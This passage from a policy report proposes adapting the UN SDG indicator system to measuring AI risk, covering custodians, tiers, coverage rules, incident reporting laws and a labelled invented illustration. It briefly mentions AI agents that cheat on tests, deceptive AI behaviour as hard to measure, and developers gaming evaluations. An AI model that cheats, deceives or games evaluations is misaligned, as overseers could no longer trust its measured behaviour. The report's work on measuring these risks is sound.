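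The network of government institutes is best placed to agree on how to test frontier models. UK AISI, for example, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the network does not include China, so its figures would be hard to present as global, and governments may hesitate to publish bad results about companies they hope will lead the world.

METR and Epoch AI already produce some of the best data series. Neither can require anything of a developer, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. They could supply data to a public custodian, as household survey programmes do for the SDGs, as long as the custodian had other sources in case either lost its funding.

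### When companies hold the data

SDG data usually begin inside a country's institutions, and a government that lacks good records usually has the authority to improve them.

The most important AI risk data come from companies, which produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. A developer knows how much computing power a training run used, how a model behaved before its safety training and how often users tried to misuse it. According to the Panel, government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. If a custodian asked the US or Chinese statistical office for such data, the office would have to ask the companies.

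The SDG rule on unofficial data would work badly for AI risk indicators. Suppose the OECD, as custodian, used METR's results to estimate how often a company's agents cheat. The figure would come from outside official statistics, so the OECD would have to reach consensus on it with the statistical office of the company's home country. The office would have no records of its own to check the figure against, so it might approve it without understanding it or rely on the company, which has an interest in the answer. The IAEG-SDGs wrote the rule to protect a country's ownership of its statistics, and a country does not own a company's test results in the same way.

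The country model suits some AI risks much better. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* from UNIN, the UN's innovation network, describes a November 2026 brief in which the Panel found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A country can measure this itself with test questions written by native speakers. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about intravenous treatment. A health ministry in the region is better placed than a Californian developer to find such errors and judge how dangerous they are.

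Countries could also report on their own laws and on harm within their borders. The SDG model therefore fits readiness and incidents reasonably well, but dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour poorly, because AI companies have most of the evidence about those.

### Half of what?

The Tier I rule, with its 50 per cent tests for countries and population in each region, is hard to apply to AI because institutions in two countries produce most notable models. According to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 of the 107 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13.

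If the United States and China reported complete data on all their models and no other country reported any, the indicator would cover 94 of the 107 models, or 88 per cent. But it would cover only two of the 193 UN member states, about 1 per cent, and roughly a fifth of the world's population. It would fail the SDG rule even if the other countries had no models to report.

The custodian could avoid this by using the rule's exemption for regions where an indicator is not relevant. If it decided that the indicator was relevant only to countries with a frontier developer, and only the United States and China had one, each would be the only relevant country in its region. Either could then keep the indicator out of Tier I by refusing to report.

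If the custodian also counted France, home of the developer Mistral AI, the region of Europe and Northern America would have two relevant countries. Data from France alone would meet the 50 per cent test for countries but fail the one for population, because France has only about 17 per cent of the two countries' people. Data from France alone should not be enough, but population is a poor test because it has little to do with where developers build models. In a hypothetical region where a small country had the leading developer and a neighbour with nine times as many people had a minor one, data from the neighbour alone would meet both tests for Tier I.

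Other denominators avoid this problem but have problems of their own. Take an invented industry of six developers:

| Developer | Country | Models | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 20 | 40% |
| B | X | 15 | 25% |
| C | X | 10 | 10% |
| D | Y | 25 | 12% |
| E | Y | 20 | 8% |
| F | Z | 10 | 5% |

Coverage then depends on what the custodian counts and on who reports:

| Denominator | Only A and B report | Only C, D, E and F report |
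|---|---|---|
| Countries | 33% | 100% |
| Developers | 33% | 67% |
| Models | 35% | 65% |
| Computing power | 65% | 35% |

If C, D, E and F report, the indicator passes a 50 per cent rule on three of the four denominators, even though the two developers with the most computing power are missing. If just A and B report, it passes only on computing power, and there is no data from two of the three countries.

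A count of developers is easy to explain, but the custodian has to decide who qualifies, and each small company it includes reduces the weight of the largest ones. A count of models is worse, because one company may release five versions of a system while another releases a single large model. Stanford's list of notable models, the source of the Panel's figures, also includes many that are not at the frontier. Computing power probably comes closest to showing where the most capable models are. But there is no agreed way to measure that either, so the measure used to grade the indicator would itself be Tier III.

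If an indicator needed data covering only 50 per cent of the world's AI development, American companies could meet the threshold alone. According to the Panel, the United States produced 55 per cent of the notable models and had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Data from every other country combined would fall short on both measures. The SDG requirement for coverage in every region would therefore be worth keeping, even if the custodian counted developers instead of countries.

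### What developers have to disclose

The European Union imposes the broadest reporting duties. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or medicine, will have to report theirs to national authorities.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way for model providers to meet their binding duties under EU law. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese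 developer was on the list.

Most of this information goes to the AI Office in confidence. In principle, the Office could collect individual returns from companies and publish totals, as a statistical office does for hospitals and farms. But with so few companies, a total could reveal an individual company's data.

In the United States, the main duties come from state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From 2027 that office must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents. These summaries could become one of the first official series on AI incidents to use compulsory reports instead of news coverage. New York's RAISE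 Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

The California law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of its frontier models don't exceed that threshold, so the law's duties for each new frontier model may not cover some of the most capable ones. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 operations and would cover more of them. The state laws may also not last, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

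A custodian could not simply add the reports together, because the definitions differ. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is hurt. A company that had signed the EU code would have to tell the AI Office within five days, but California's definition covers stolen weights only if death or injury follows. An event that met both definitions would be counted twice unless someone matched the reports.

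### What developers volunteer

The main international reporting channel is the one described in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD launched it in February 2025 at the request of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, to monitor a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Organisations fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks. The OECD publishes their answers in full under their names and asks them to update their reports every year.

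Published participation figures for the first round vary. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 for the OECD, and the round eventually produced 25 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

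The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, partly to attract smaller organisations, and listed 55 that had pledged to use it. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, along with the Paris transport operator RATP, the retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on it, though they could have submitted reports later.

Participation in the framework can therefore double while its coverage of frontier developers falls. In the first round, the OECD had reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies that now make the strongest public models. Only one of them was on the pledge list. A count of participants would have risen from 25 to 55 without showing this drop, which is a good reason to choose the denominator before the data arrive.

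The OECD does not check the reports the way WHO checks a death register. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that being on the OECD's list is not an endorsement or certification. The reports are useful evidence of what companies are willing to state publicly under their own names. A custodian could count, for example, how many leading developers report outside testing before release, but the count would not verify that the testing took place.

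The OECD began analysing the new reports in November 2026. Version 2.0 asks different questions of model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. This should produce more relevant answers, but a company's 2026 report may not be comparable with its 2025 one, so the series could break after one round.

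## What would an SDG-style scheme for AI need to change, and is it worth building?

The SDG rules rely on methods staying sound once governments have agreed on them, and on countries holding the data. Neither is a safe assumption for AI, so parts of the system would need new rules, though others could transfer almost unchanged. No published proposal appears to apply both custodians and tiers to AI risk, so the scheme described here is this report's own, based on the SDG record and the known problems of measuring AI.

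### What carries over

Each AI risk indicator should have one named custodian that compiles the figures, consults the parties the figures describe and takes responsibility for mistakes. The SDG rules have no procedure for replacing a custodian that closes, so an AI scheme should also name a successor to each custodian at the start.

Public metadata would carry over too, with an exception for dangerous material. The custodian of a chip count could publish every step of its method. For a test of hazardous abilities, the custodian would publish the definition, scoring rules, spending limit and margin of error but keep the tasks secret. At least two outside institutes would rerun the test and publish their results. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, so the metadata would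 have to describe these as well as the model.

The third feature worth copying is the open list of indicators that have no agreed method. Custodian agencies told the IAEG-SDGs that this list, Tier III, had made it possible to define new measures fairly quickly in areas nobody had measured before, such as governance. The UN has since stopped admitting indicators without an agreed method. An AI scheme that excluded them would leave out most of what governments want to know.

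### What has to change

The main changes are these:

| Feature | SDG practice | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Considered in reviews, not part of the tier | A separate public rating |
| Duration of approval | No end date | An expiry date for every method |
| Demotion | Routine only when data run short | Also routine when a method comes into doubt |
| Coverage | Countries and population | Developers and computing power, where companies hold the data |
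| Size | About 230 indicators | About ten |

An indicator would get a validity rating of A if independent evidence showed that it rises and falls with the harm or behaviour it stands for, B if the link was plausible and partly tested, and C if nobody had tested the link or the evidence was against it. A count of AI chips could reach Tier I and still be rated C as a measure of danger.

Governments would decide an indicator's tier, because the tier records whether they agree on a method, but scientists should decide its validity rating. Custodian agencies complained to the IAEG-SDGs that some decision-making bodies lacked subject expertise, which slowed the work. The UN's Scientific Panel could probably assign the ratings, since it assesses existing research and its findings don't need government approval.

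**Expiry.** The custodian could calculate an expiry date from how much room a test has left. If the longest tasks in a test are h times as long as those the best agent can now complete, and that length doubles every d months, the agent will reach the top of the test in

d × log₂(h) months.

If the length of task that the best agents can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, a test with tasks four times that length would last about seven months, and one with tasks 16 times that length would last about 14. If a committee met once a year, the first test would be useless by its next meeting. Physical counts could have much later expiry dates, perhaps three years out. If nobody renewed an indicator's method by its expiry date, the indicator would drop to Tier III automatically.

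**Demotion.** Any government, custodian or outside evaluator could challenge a method by publishing its evidence. The custodian would keep publishing the figure but mark it as disputed, and the governments would have 60 days to decide. They would have to give reasons, because custodian agencies told the IAEG-SDGs that it had applied the tier criteria inconsistently, which led to disputes. The deadline would make requests harder to ignore. The IAEG-SDGs reportedly ignored requests from countries that questioned methods it had approved.

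**Coverage.** For measures of frontier models, the custodian would keep a public list of leading developers. In each country with at least 10 per cent of the list's total computing power, Tier I would require data covering at least half of the listed developers and at least half of their computing power.

In the invented industry of six developers, country X has 75 per cent of the computing power, Y has 20 and Z has 5. Reports from X's two largest developers and Y's larger one would be enough for Tier I, but reports from all three developers in X would not. The developer in Z could not keep the indicator out of Tier I by refusing to report, but the two in Y could if both refused. That seems right, because a figure without Y would not be global. Counting developers as well would make the result depend less on the custodian's estimates of computing power.

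MIT's risk repository lists 1,600 AI risks, according to The Global Observatory, so a scheme that tried to cover them all would soon be larger than the SDG framework. The IAEG-SDGs recommends that future frameworks consider a small global core set of indicators, with separate thematic sets for specialists.

The World Internet Conference sorts frontier risks into five areas: criminal misuse, information integrity, critical systems, slow social effects such as those on jobs and education, and catastrophe. One risk indicator and one safeguard indicator for each area would make ten indicators. Some would have no measure at first, because existing measures were not built to track information integrity or slow social effects. The public list would still include the indicators that have no measure.

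### An illustration: serious AI incidents, 2027 to 2033

The following story, including its dates and figures, is invented. It shows how the rules would work for an indicator that counts serious AI incidents. Countries would report the incidents, so the SDG coverage rule would apply.

| Year | Event | Tier | Validity | Method expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A custodian proposes the indicator | III | Not rated | |
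| 2028 | Eight countries run a pilot | III | Not rated | |
| 2029 | Governments accept the method | II | B | 2032 |
| 2030 | Enough countries report in every region | I | B | 2032 |
| 2031 | One failure harms thousands of firms, and countries count it differently | III | C | Withdrawn |
| 2032 | Governments accept a repaired method | II | B | 2035 |
| 2033 | Enough countries use the new method | I | B | 2035 |

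The custodian starts from the World Internet Conference's definition of an incident, an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. Under that definition, a customer losing ten dollars would count as an incident, so the custodian limits the indicator to events that cause death or serious injury, stop an essential service for a day, or cost a victim more than $1 million.

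In the pilot, officials from two countries classify the same 200 reports and agree on only 142. Most disagreements involve cases where an AI system gave bad advice but a person made the decision. The custodian writes a rule for these cases, and in a second round the officials agree on 178.

The pilot also estimates the total number of incidents, including those missing from the records. Companies have reported 120 incidents to regulators, the press has covered 90, and 45 are on both lists. The press therefore covered 45 of the 120 reported incidents, or 37.5 per cent. If it covered the same share of all incidents, the total would be 240. This estimate is probably too low because the worst incidents are likely to be on both lists, and the metadata include that warning.

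The estimate reaches 340 incidents in 2030. In 2031, a faulty update makes 4,000 copies of a purchasing agent, each in a different firm, lose more than $1 million apiece on the same day. One country has 600 of those firms and records 600 incidents, while the other countries jointly record one. The world total for 2031 is about 990, nearly three times the 2030 figure, and more than half of it is due to that country's counting rule.

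Two governments challenge the method. The custodian marks the 2031 figure as disputed, and within 60 days the governments move the indicator to Tier III, since they have no agreed way to count such an event. Under SDG practice it could have stayed in Tier I, because every country was still reporting.

The custodian repairs the indicator by publishing two figures, one for separate failures and one for organisations harmed. It can recalculate the earlier years because it kept the individual reports as well as the totals. Failures rise from 318 in 2030 to 371 in 2031, while organisations harmed rise from 470 to 4,600. A minister who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge the year.

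The process would probably go less smoothly in practice than in the story. A government that disliked its own figures could file repeated challenges, and 60 days is very little time for an international decision. Continuing to publish a disputed figure removes some of the incentive to challenge it, because the challenge doesn't take the figure out of public view.

### What governments would gain

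The most direct benefit is a series of measurements that people can compare from year to year. Fournier-Tombs asks in The Global Observatory how anyone could tell whether AI policy was working without comparing risk levels over time. The Panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but few that measure their effect in the real world. Some measure only inputs, such as money spent. The Panel warns that governance could become symbolic without effective measurement.

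A public list would also make gaps harder to overlook. A parliament that saw "no agreed method" beside deceptive behaviour for the third year running could ask why, whereas today it would have to notice for itself that the figure was missing. The custodian agency would also be answerable for errors in its figures. At present, a government that doubts a developer's safety results can raise those doubts only with the developer. Leading developers now restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds, but according to the Panel they define those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification.

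The public list might also speed up work on methods, as the SDG list may have done. That pressure could work well for AI indicators because several measures lack only an agreement between governments, which is cheaper to get than a new household survey in 100 countries.

### Objections

Speed is the hardest problem. The UN took about four years to empty Tier III, but an AI test can become useless in months. Governments could avoid some of the delay by approving a procedure for renewing a test instead of approving each test. Statisticians already do this with consumer prices, where they agree on rules for replacing old products in the basket and don't need a new agreement each time people stop buying something. When a test is replaced, the custodian would run the old and new tests on the same models, link the two series of results and publish the size of the break between them.

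This would suit a measure of task length, where the quantity is clear and only the tasks need replacing. It would help much less with deceptive behaviour, because evaluators still disagree about what to count. A realistic scheme might therefore produce good series on chips, incidents and national readiness within a few years, but mostly blanks for the abilities that governments fear most. It still seems worth building, since it would be cheap compared with the SDG system and the blanks would show where measures are missing, but governments could not rely on it for early warning of a new danger.

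The scheme could also create false assurance. The IAEG-SDGs found that pressure to produce SDG data often put volume and compliance ahead of quality. A government could submit its AI data every year and believe it had the risk under control. Publishing the validity rating next to the tier would help, as would replacing the tier numerals with plain words such as "agreed method, wide data", but a low incident count would still be no reassurance about the worst risks. The scheme should also never combine its indicators into a single score, because that would let good data on chips hide missing data on weapons.

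Companies could also game the indicators by training on material that resembles the tests or by submitting a version that the public never uses. The custodian could reduce this by choosing the tasks itself and having outside institutes test the public version without warning. Keeping legal limits separate from the indicators would also weaken the motive, as with perplexity, but an indicator with no consequences may get little attention. Gaming is also a problem without such a scheme, because developers now choose which of their results to share.

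Governments and companies could try to capture the scheme. The IAEG-SDGs came under political pressure in its early years, and AI developers would have both the data and many of the experts. If scientists set the validity ratings, anyone who wanted a flattering measure would have to persuade two bodies. The custodian could also publicly name developers that refused to report. Neither safeguard would work if the scientists depended on funding from governments they might embarrass, and the Scientific Panel relies partly on voluntary contributions.

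The reporting burden is easier to limit. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions on AI governance, and it would be unfair to send them a long questionnaire they had no part in writing. These countries would not have to report on most of the core indicators, because the data come from developers, chip sales and a few testing institutes. For incidents and readiness, one coordinator in each country could check and submit everything. The monitoring system of the Sendai Framework, a UN agreement on reducing disaster risk, already does this. According to the IAEG-SDGs, ministries and other contributors enter partial data, and a national coordinator validates them.

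### Expert assessment without fixed indicators

Governments could instead rely on experts who review the evidence each year and publish their conclusions. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British think tank BISI, more than 100 independent experts wrote the latest International AI Safety Report, which came out on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references. The UN Panel's July report is a similar review.

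Conflicting evidence is easier to convey in prose than in numbers. The Panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Averaging the two would hide the most interesting finding, that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Prose also lets the Panel explain that nobody yet understands how much more likely AI makes a deliberate pandemic, whereas an indicator would simply be blank.

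The weakness of a narrative report is that its experts decide afresh each year what to emphasise. If one report has three pages on cyberattacks and the next has six, readers cannot tell whether the risk has doubled or the authors have changed. Governments have little reason to choose between a narrative report and a fixed set of indicators, because the indicators would make the report much stronger and the experts' explanations would make the indicators safer to use.

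### Layers of indicators, as in the biodiversity framework

The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which governments adopted in 2022 to halt the loss of nature, has several kinds of indicator instead of a single list. The IAEG-SDGs presents it as a possible model. Headline indicators form the core, component indicators add detail, and binary indicators record yes-or-no answers. A separate section covers qualitative issues that cut across the targets.

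For AI, headline indicators could include serious incidents and installed computing capacity. The component layer could hold specific tests, which evaluators would replace as models improved without changing the headline indicators. A binary indicator could record whether a country requires companies to report serious incidents. This would be easier to collect than a readiness score, but it would also record a yes for countries that don't enforce the requirement.

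About 41 per cent of the biodiversity framework's headline indicators have methods that use or encourage spatial data, such as satellite images. Satellites can observe forests and large data centres whether or not a ministry reports on them. But spatial data has not solved the shortage of money and staff, which the IAEG-SDGs names as the main obstacle to monitoring the framework. The group expects many countries to be unable to report without more support.

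An AI scheme could use layers to sort indicators by importance, with headline indicators at the top, and tiers to sort them by readiness, with Tier I the most ready. Its designers should probably expect some headline indicators to start in Tier III.

### The Belém climate indicators

Climate adaptation resembles AI risk in that governments agree it matters but have no single unit for measuring it. They set 11 adaptation targets at the COP28 climate conference in 2023 and adopted 59 indicators at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, according to the OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026).

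The adaptation indicators that governments adopted at Belém differed from those their experts had proposed. *Next Steps for the Belém Adaptation Indicators* (2026), by the US climate policy centre C2ES, reports that expert groups submitted 100 indicators in September 2025, the maximum governments had allowed. In the last days of the conference, the presidency presented a different list of 59. Several groups of countries objected after its formal adoption, and some questioned its scientific basis. Governments had also had concerns about the experts' list, so adopting it unchanged might not have ended the dispute.

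Many of the indicators were substantially modified and will be hard to put into practice, according to LSE's *COP30 agrees on framework to track global climate resilience*. One is the proportion of critical water and sanitation systems that are resilient to climate hazards under different warming scenarios. To calculate it, a country has to decide what "resilient" means and which scenarios to use. The indicator also covers resilience "as an outcome of adaptation actions where applicable", so the country may have to separate the effect of its adaptation work from the effects of other changes.

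Countries report voluntarily and choose which indicators suit them. IDDRI, a French policy institute, expects this flexibility to limit how far anyone can add up the national results, but agreement depended partly on it. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, attributes the cautious outcome partly to developing countries' worries about missing data, gaps in the methods and a mismatch with national priorities.

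The repairs are now under way. *From aspiration to application* (2026), from the London research institute IIED, calls for early pilots and clearer methods and metadata. Countries are testing the 59 indicators at their own discretion, according to Hong's report from the COP31 talks in Antalya, *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (2026). The OECD's *Unpacking the Belém decision on the Global Goal on Adaptation* examines where a lack of data, capacity or methods may hold them back. In November 2026, COP31 approved more work, including a technical task force that will draw on the tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But guidance on using the indicators is not due until November 2027, a year after the start of the global climate review they were meant to inform.

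The UN also adopted unfinished SDG indicators in 2016, but it marked each one as unfinished and required a custodian to submit a work plan. The experience at Belém suggests that AI indicators should have their metadata before diplomats vote on them, or be labelled as lacking it. It also suggests that an AI scheme that negotiated its final list overnight could spend its first two years working out what its indicators mean.

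### Measuring AI's contribution to the SDGs first

In *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025), the US policy organisation Aspen Digital argues instead that the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue should first work out what AI is supposed to achieve. The panel's priority would be metrics for AI's effect on the SDGs, including benchmarks that show whether AI systems are fit for problems such as food security and gender equality. Without them, it argues, the industry may pursue aims that are unrelated to the goals or even work against them. Aspen Digital made the proposal in February 2025, before the panel existed, and wanted the panel to meet at least quarterly and publish regular updates.

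The proposal has a practical advantage because the SDG indicators already have custodians, metadata and data from most countries. It might also appeal to governments that see AI mainly as a chance to develop and suspect that talk of risk is meant to hold them back.

Outcomes are hard to attribute to AI. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the Panel reports that it saved thousands of them from preventable blindness. But it worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. A national blindness figure would reflect the software, the clinics and everything else that changed in those years. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without it, and a statistical office cannot report a study like that every year.

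Benchmarks for particular uses avoid that problem and would be worth having. A test of whether a model gives safe medical advice in Tigrinya, for example, would measure both a benefit and a risk. But SDG indicators would not reflect a model's ability to help with a cyberattack until someone carried one out, and perhaps not even then. Metrics of AI's contribution to development could therefore form a thematic set alongside the core indicators, but putting them first would delay the measurements that are most useful before any harm occurs.
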